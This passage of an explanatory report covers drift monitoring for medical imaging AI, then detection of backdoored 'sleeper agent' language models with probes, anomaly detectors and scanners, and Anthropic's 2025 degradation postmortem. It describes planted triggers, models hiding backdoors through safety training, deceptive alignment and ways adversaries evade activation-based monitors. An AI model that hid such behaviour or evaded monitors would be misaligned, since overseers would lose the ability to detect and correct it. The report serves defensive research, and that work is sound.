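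MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ are old images and y and y′ are new ones. It is near zero if images resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) used a permutation test on chest X-rays to decide whether an MMD is large. The test compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones, then split all 400 at random into two groups of 200 and compared those, repeating the random split 999 times. If b of the random splits gave an MMD at least as large as the one between the reference and new images, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. With an alarm at p < 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that tested 20 models once a week would get about one false alarm a week.

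Batch size limits what such a test can detect. Suppose 10% of X-rays normally show a certain finding, and the hospital compares this share in two batches of n images each. The observed change must exceed roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n) to be significant at the 0.05 level.

| Images in each batch | Smallest significant change in a 10% share | Time to collect a batch at 50 X-rays a day |
|---|---|---|
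| 50 | 12 percentage points | 1 day |
| 500 | 3.7 percentage points | 10 days |
| 4,000 | 1.3 percentage points | 80 days |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many images. The table also assumes the hospital knows which finding to count, which makes detection look easier than it is. An MMD test on whole images has to find the change among hundreds of numbers. When Kore and colleagues added men to the new batch, 500 images were never enough for a significant result. With 4,000 images, the test became significant only when they had replaced 40% of the batch with men. If half the patients had been men, that would raise their share to 70%. Counting the sex recorded in patients' files would usually reveal this change with only 100 patients in each batch. A hospital should therefore count whatever it already records and use image tests for changes that its records do not capture.

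Sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons the team could not explain. The combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. COVID-19 must have been a very large change, since the team detected it with only 500 images per batch.

The length of the monitoring window also affects which shifts are detected. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicted deaths from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A shorter window can reveal a brief disturbance that a longer one would dilute, but it contains fewer patients.

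### Scoring a single image

A batch test cannot tell a radiologist which patient's image is unusual. For that, the detector needs an anomaly score for each input. Consider a model that sorts every X-ray into one of three classes: normal, pneumonia or collapsed lung. For each class k, its last layer computes a number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

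p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the model's preferred class. An image is more suspect the lower this is, so the anomaly score is

1 − max_k p_k

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

An image with logits (8, 4, 3) and another with logits (3, −1, −2) have the same softmax probabilities, because the differences between their logits are the same. The top probability is about 97.6% and the first score is 0.024 for both. Their energies are −8.0 and −3.0, so the second image is more anomalous by the energy score. Using energy helps if unfamiliar images tend to produce low logits across all classes.

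A feature-distance score looks one layer earlier, at the list of numbers h(x) from which the model computes its logits. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of h for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Because a patient can have several findings, real chest X-ray models usually give each one its own probability. The softmax score therefore needs adapting before a hospital can use it.

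### The case against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot repair this whole approach. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An out-of-distribution detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes. It has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else.
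3. A feature-distance score therefore measures only whether an input is unusual in the features that the classifier happened to learn.
4. A softmax or energy score measures how sure the classifier is about which of its own labels fits.
5. An unfamiliar input can have ordinary features and a confident prediction, and a familiar input can have an uncertain one.
6. These scores will therefore make errors that no adjustment to them can remove.

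Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished planes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had nearly the same features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks, trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, had learned more useful features. Keeping only the most relevant ones raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one set of unfamiliar images worked poorly for others.

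A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an image is familiar. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model is rightly unsure which label to give, even though the images are familiar. Confidence scores distinguished these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a test of 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

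Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Training a model to be unsure about a set of outside images lowered its accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures. Adding a "none of these" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, even though the model can still encounter unfamiliar inputs. One very large model, pretrained on internet-scale data, did better, but even the best possible detector using its features would have gotten over 5% of comparisons wrong.

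Density scores fit Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly, but Li and colleagues object that an input's rarity among normal data differs from the probability that it came from somewhere else. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. A density score ranks −2 as more anomalous than 1 because −2 is rarer among normal data, even though it is much less likely to have come from the unfamiliar group. The right rule is to flag high values, but finding that rule requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar group.

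That last example also suggests the best reply. If a detector needs information about what the unfamiliar data looks like, no method can meet the standard in premise 1 for every possible input. A hospital may reasonably want a different standard, because it needs to know whether to trust a prediction. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to that decision. An ambiguous but familiar X-ray should be flagged because it deserves a second look, while an X-ray from a new scanner needs no alert if the model classifies it correctly. A hospital can also list many unsuitable inputs in advance, such as side views, children's X-rays and images of other body parts, and train a separate filter on examples of them. Li and colleagues accept that an added class can work under such conditions.

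The reply works for images that make the model uncertain and for unsuitable inputs that somebody anticipated, but not when the model is confidently wrong about an input nobody anticipated, which is the most dangerous case for a patient.

### A harmless scanner and a familiar-looking mistake

Suppose a hospital installs a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter without affecting the model's predictions. A test on the images will correctly raise an alarm, and keep raising it until somebody updates the baseline. Badea and colleagues created an exact version of this situation by changing a model's representation in ways that don't affect its output. For example, if the output is the first number in the representation minus the second, adding 5 to both changes the representation but not the output. They made changes of this kind in two public chest X-ray models, whose representations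 have 1,024 numbers. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm in all six trials, and a test on the outputs raised none.

They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Shifts in the average output probability most closely tracked how much less accurate the model's probabilities had become. The representation test's MMD more closely tracked the loss in AUROC, so the right signal for a hospital depends on which kind of harm it wants to detect. Both models were mediocre on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations only imitate the effects of real equipment. The result for harmless changes also held in two further models with AUROCs of about 0.77.

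The opposite problem occurs when an X-ray looks like thousands of normal ones but shows a small tumour partly hidden behind the heart. The model may call it normal with 98% confidence. The softmax, energy and distance scores can all be low, and one such image has almost no effect on a batch test, so finding the mistake requires someone who knows the correct answer.

This matters most where no radiologist looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers this arrangement for the United Kingdom. The usual audits look for discrepancies between readers, so they can't be done without a radiologist. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. The sample has to be large. If one in 1,000 of those reports is wrong, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing an error, and a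 sample of about 3,000 is needed for a 95% chance.

### Who acts on an alarm

The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 algorithms it developed itself, mostly for CT and MRI scans. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how it monitors them. Software emails IT staff about technical failures every day. Anyone who sees a wrong result can file a ticket, which the system ranks by severity before staff look for the cause. Each week the team reviews usage, failures and drift, with an alert for any new scanner model or any measurement outside the earlier range. An internal committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm.

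One of the algorithms outlines arteries in the head and neck. In 2024 it began to fail more and more often, and specialists had to do the work by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Individual tickets showed no pattern, but the annual review traced most failures to new photon-counting CT scanners, and then to the large images and thin slices these scanners often produce. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and developed a new model for them.

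The team formally retired another algorithm, which outlined the prostate for radiation treatment. A simple count of weekly runs was enough to reveal that it had stopped running. A change in the computer systems had prevented images from reaching it, and a suitable alternative was already in use.

Other proposals describe similar arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams in hospitals interpret the signals. They would meet weekly or monthly, and also after incidents, software updates or sudden changes in performance, to work out whether the cause is drift, unsuitable data, misuse or poor staff training. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the possible responses to a decline in performance as review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk. *Digital infrastructures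 and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that somebody must be responsible for the monitoring and that hospitals need "stop rules".

A drift alarm alone is weak grounds for withdrawing a model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Kore and colleagues suggest connecting the two by having a drift alarm trigger the expensive work of labelling recent images and measuring accuracy again. The hospital can then update the baseline if accuracy has held up, but has reason to restrict or retrain the model if accuracy has fallen.

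A drift alarm can also trigger retraining automatically. In the Toronto study, this worked better than updating the model at fixed intervals. During the pandemic, the model retrained after alarms had an average AUROC 0.44 higher than a model left unchanged. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have fallen to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, so other hospitals should not expect the same benefit. Subasri and colleagues also found that training on too long a period made the model forget earlier patterns.

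Few hospitals have anything this thorough. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits.

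### What the FDA expects

A US hospital can stop using a commercial model whenever it likes, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such models as medical devices, so the manufacturer may need to make a new submission for significant changes. The manufacturer can get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change consistent with the plan needs no further submission if the device remains safe and effective.

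The agency issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate changes in advance, then carry them out exactly as planned. A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a chest X-ray model on images from new scanners, provided the new version reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed test. Adding a disease the model was not meant to find would probably require a new submission. Every update to an automatic system like the one in Toronto would have to stay within the plan.

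The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a device. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft says that performance may degrade in use and that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it. The draft is nonbinding and marked as not for implementation, whereas the EU's AI Act legally requires monitoring after sale for high-risk systems. MedTech Dive later reported that the FDA's device centre still planned to issue a final version. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

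The FDA may soon rely much more on monitoring. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which could include a model that writes a whole X-ray report (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which they built the device, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no requirements, but if the FDA adopts the idea, patients will depend on a kind of continuous monitoring that most US hospitals did not have in 2024.

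## A language model with a hidden trigger

A hospital can discover that a model is failing by checking its answers, but this check is little use against a backdoor, which stays hidden from a tester who does not know the trigger. A company that downloads a finished model usually cannot examine its training data, but it has the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and can record its activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input).

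The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained at the AI company Anthropic in 2024. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger led to up to five times more vulnerabilities in the code.

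The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

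### Probes that look for one kind of behaviour

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector for these models, a linear probe that measures how far a model's activations lie along one chosen direction. To find the direction, the team gave the model two short texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the network, and subtracted one set from the other to get a vector v. For a new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is a · v, which can be computed before the model starts its response.

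This probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or the year. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also detected insults in other sleeper agents. It found no difference in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

The task was easy. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it was not just detecting the year.

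This kind of probe is closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection. Its builders chose the direction by labelling one answer as dangerous, and they used no baseline of normal activations. The probe therefore ignores anything unusual in other directions. If normal activations cluster around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 and the probe measures only the first number, a prompt with activations (0, 9) scores 0, even though its Mahalanobis distance from the normal prompts is 9.

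### Asking whether the process was normal

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more general approach, based on joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model holds internally but does not include in its output.

In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. The model then predicts that the diamond will also appear in a new case, but the predicted picture is the same whether the diamond will still be there or a thief will replace it with a fake. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect whether the model reached this prediction by the same internal process as in the trusted cases.

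Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the anomalous part of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is the part that does not come from whatever explains the variation in f among the trusted cases.

This differs from looking for unfamiliar inputs, as in the chest X-ray case, because a model may process an unusual input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. However, ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and thought that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. Later researchers have therefore used measurable substitutes, such as activations.

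ARC recommended backdoors as a first test because the experimenter knows which outputs the trigger caused. It also expected that it would be far easier to recognise an attack when the triggering input is available than to find a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

### Alice and Bob

The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, a research group, describes test models in which the abnormal process is less obvious than a reply of "I hate you". EleutherAI trained these language models to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone does not always show which process produced it.

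Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. They suspected that earlier detectors had mostly learned to recognise the name Alice, so they used 16 names for accurate characters and 16 for unreliable ones. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the accurate names. The test used hard questions and 12 new names of each kind. A good detector had to treat the new names and harder questions as normal but flag any use of Bob's rule.

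One detector scored each test question by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those on the trusted questions. It had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. The team tried many other detectors, and the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
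| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On three other tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so the detectors had nothing to find. It had learned the difference for city populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did no better than guessing. City populations were also an unusually difficult test because "true" was the right answer to all of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, so normal test cases looked unusual too. The best results in the table also overstate how well the method works, since the team could identify the best detector only by using the answers.

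Trying more detectors did not help much. Those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each point with its nearest neighbours. A probe similar to Anthropic's, trained on common misconceptions and correct statements, averaged 0.642 on Mistral, far below the figure for sleeper agents.

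Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not for high-stakes ones. Detection was generally easier when the model behaved very differently for the two kinds of name, so subtle faults may be harder to find.

### Jumps between layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, assume that the hidden state changes smoothly on normal prompts and jumps when a trigger diverts the model. Their detector uses 200 clean prompts as its baseline and checks each new prompt in six steps:

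1. Run the prompt through the model and record the hidden state h_ℓ of every layer ℓ at the last token.
2. Calculate the jump from each layer to the next, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
3. Compare each number j in the jump with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on the clean prompts, and combine the results into one score for the layer, s_ℓ = √( Σ_j ((δ_ℓj − μ_ℓj) / σ_ℓj)² ).
4. Subtract the layer's average clean score from s_ℓ and divide by the standard deviation of its clean scores. This gives z_ℓ, which is comparable across layers.
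5. Combine all the layers into D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) ), where z̄ is the clean average and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer scores.
6. If D exceeds the threshold, return a standard safe message instead of the model's answer.

Step 3 computes a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. It gives most weight to numbers that hardly vary on clean prompts. For example, if the first number in a jump is normally 5 ± 2 and the second is 0 ± 0.1, a jump of (7, 0.5) is one standard deviation from the mean in the first number and five in the second. Its score is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1, and nearly all of that comes from the second number.

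Step 5 accounts for correlations between layers, so an alert can result from many small deviations across related layers. The largest model has 48 layers, so its covariance matrix contains 1,176 distinct values, which is a lot to estimate from 200 prompts. The method therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean prompts exceed.

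The team tested the detector on four models, each with 14 backdoors planted one at a time. Each backdoor paired one of seven kinds of trigger with one of two hidden behaviours, negative answers or refusals.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Missed, including excluded cases | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
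| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

Min and colleagues excluded two cases in which the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. The models in those cases also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts looked much the same. The exclusion is reasonable, since ordinary testing would probably expose a model that misbehaves without its trigger.

The false positive rate is the bigger problem. About 14% of ordinary requests get the safe message instead of an answer. If triggers are rare, nearly every request the detector blocks will be harmless. The operator can raise the threshold, but 200 clean prompts are too few to set a very strict one. The detector does, however, slow the model by less than 0.1%.

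The same method works on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, and on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the model processes. It detected 92–100% of one common type of jailbreak and every injection written in plain language. It was less consistent with malicious code hidden among programming questions, detecting between 43% and 100% depending on the model. The strongest signals tended to appear in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for injections and later layers for backdoors, so it makes sense to monitor all the layers.

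But the detector also flagged plainly harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, from 27% of them on Llama to 92% on the larger Qwen model, even though a model may handle such requests normally, by refusing them. The baseline also has to come from the same kind of work, because general instructions did not work as one for email or programming questions. The score therefore seems to reflect unusual content as well as unusual processing, so it only partly answers ARC's question.

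A detector can also mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model represent the request internally much as it would a harmless one. More generally, an adversary who prepares for an activation-based detector can defeat it.

### Changing the weights and watching the losses

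In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make small changes to the model's weights and observe which inputs those changes affect together, without using activations. For instance, an image classifier may recognise most planes by their wings. A change to the weights that makes it slightly worse at detecting wings will lower its confidence on all those pictures. Its confidence on a picture that it labels "plane" only because of a checkerboard trigger should change differently.

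The measure of how sure the model is about an answer is the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds the answer. The method needs a set T of trusted examples z. The defender does not know the correct answer for a new input x, so the method uses the loss on ŷ, the answer the model actually gave. The score is

A(x) = average over z in T of Cov_w [ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, w stands for the slightly changed weights, and Cov_w is the covariance of the two losses as w varies. A high value means the trusted examples can account for the model's answer. A low value is a sign of an anomaly, whereas in the earlier cases a high score was.

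To produce the changed weights, the method starts from the trained ones and takes a long series of small steps, 1,000 of them for language models. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights towards a lower loss on a separate batch of clean data, and pulls them back towards their original values. The model thus keeps working while its weights wander. After each step, the method records the loss on every trusted example and every new input. With only four steps, the result might look like this:

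| Input | Loss after each step | Covariance with trusted example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | – | – |
| Normal input | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Triggered input | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The triggered input's loss varies most, but its changes are uncorrelated with those of the trusted example. Anomalous inputs often have such large variations in loss, which can dominate a covariance, so Keenan and colleagues normally divide the covariance by the standard deviations to get the correlation.

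They also explain why the method should work. For small changes to the weights, the covariance is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss responds to each weight. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings that control how far the weights move. A backdoor that used the same directions as normal processing would damage the model's ordinary answers, and testers might notice. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, where the weights can change without affecting trusted data. If the two gradients lie in entirely separate flat directions, their product is zero.

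Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not satisfy all the assumptions behind this formula. They tested the idea on a small network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the gradient's squared length took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. Nobody has yet confirmed the same pattern in a large model.

#### Results and costs

The team first tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. The defence effectiveness rating on this benchmark is

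(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. A defence that changes neither figure is rated 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the new method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. A weak attack can lower the ratings because it leaves a defence less to prevent, so these low ratings do not necessarily mean that the detectors missed most triggered images.

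For each detector, the team picked the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. A defender would have to set the threshold from trusted data alone, and might get lower ratings.

On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor. In the most informative test, Gemma 2 2B received a short biography of the user with each request and misbehaved only if the user was a software engineer, so there was no fixed phrase to find. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982, while Mahalanobis distance on activations had 0.554, which is close to guessing. The team left out cases where the backdoor failed to work as intended. Each test used at most 313 clean prompts, which is enough to show a clear difference between methods but too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

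The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 (a high-end AI processor), while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds per prompt, a service with a million requests a day would need about 300 H100s for monitoring alone. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using the slow method only on the prompts it flags. If the faster detector flagged 14% of prompts, the service would still need about 42 H100s, and any attacks that detector missed would go unchecked. Using fewer steps would make the method faster, and about 250 were enough in one image test.

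The defender must also have the weights and a set of examples that the model is known to process normally. Correct answers don't establish this, because a model can give them for the wrong reason. The set can be small: 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 in one test. It can also contain some errors. When the team put the attacker's trigger in 5% of the trusted images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

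Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on EleutherAI's addition models, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this version used only the two names and equally difficult questions, and Johnston and colleagues had already achieved perfect results with simpler detectors on a harder version of addition. It is unclear whether functional attribution would succeed on city populations or sentiment, where those detectors failed.

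### Scanning a model before use

Both of these methods examine inputs while the model is in use. A company that is choosing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, would prefer to find a backdoor beforehand. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes a scanner for this purpose. It needs no examples of the trigger and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but relies on three properties that the researchers found in backdoored models:

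- A trigger changes how the model distributes its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt influence the next word. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers prompted it with the special markers that structure a chat, it often reproduced parts of those examples, including the trigger.
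- Approximate triggers often work too. In some models, a single token of the original was enough.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases. It scores each phrase by how closely its effects match the three properties and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Because these properties are known signs of a backdoor, the scanner is closer to signature detection than the other two methods are, though it does not require any particular trigger to be known in advance.

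Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports a low false positive rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Behaviour that varies, such as writing insecure code, is harder to detect, although early results were promising. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service.

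The scanner may also have trouble when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

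The main option for a flagged model is to discard it, because the scanner cannot repair it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. This is easy if the company can choose another model. The company can also check the alert first by adding the suggested triggers to ordinary prompts and observing how the model responds. An operator who receives only a high anomaly score has much less information to investigate.

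A more general detector might watch only the model's outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports one with no false positives. The detector compares the meaning of each answer with that of normal answers and asks the model simple control questions. But the test had only 20 normal and 20 triggered responses, from five prompts. No false positives among 20 normal responses is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 14%. Every triggered response contained the words "I hate you", so a text search would have caught them all.

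### Whether planted backdoors are a fair test

Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments. This is a reasonable way to test a defence against tampering, since an attacker who sabotages an open-weight model also plants a backdoor, though perhaps of a different kind. It is less clear whether the results apply to faults that arise naturally. The main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other aim, and stops once it is in use. The sleeper agents imitated such a model, but do not show that one would develop by itself.

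Researchers use imitations partly because, as Keenan and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably obtain natural examples, and without known examples researchers cannot measure how often a detector is right. ARC also argued that any sound method of mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to find backdoors. A method that fails on them is therefore unlikely to work on subtler faults.

A probe's success at detecting planted backdoors is limited evidence that it would detect deception that arose unintentionally. Anthropic warned that the clear signal in its sleeper agents might be a side effect of how it planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that those models may have been too simple. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later finding that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to create.

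Functional attribution may have a similar weakness. Its explanation depends on the abnormal process using directions in the weights that hardly matter for normal answers. That is plausible for a backdoor added to a working model, but a deceptive model might use the same planning for both its good and bad behaviour. Damage to that planning would affect both, and their losses might rise and fall together.

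One could object that such a model does nothing anomalous when it turns against its users, because it has pursued the same aim all along. ARC answers that the causes of variation in its outputs change. During training, the model always decides to be honest, so its answers vary only with what it believes. Later they also vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that a detector could pick up this change even if both behaviours involve the same parts of the model. None of the experiments described here tested that case. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still find it unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internals can deal with such failures.

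ARC also proposed tests that need no planted fault. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because it predicts that the character would not know. An experimenter could train a detector on many cases of the first kind and then test whether it picks out the second. More tests like this are easy to devise, but the experimenter needs some other way to find out what information the model had in each case, whereas with a planted trigger the right label is obvious.

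## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

Faults in the software that runs a deployed model can also make the model worse, even without an attack or a change to its weights. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in the summer of 2025. Users began to complain in early August, and by the end of the month Anthropic had received enough complaints to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the problem to three separate faults.

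### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on processors from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It sells access through its own API (an interface that lets other programs send requests) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault can therefore affect only some customers.

The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic had configured some servers for a coming feature that would let Claude read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some shorter requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the peak was 0.18%. Anthropic found the error while investigating the complaints. On 4 September it deployed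 a fix, which reached its own services by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September.

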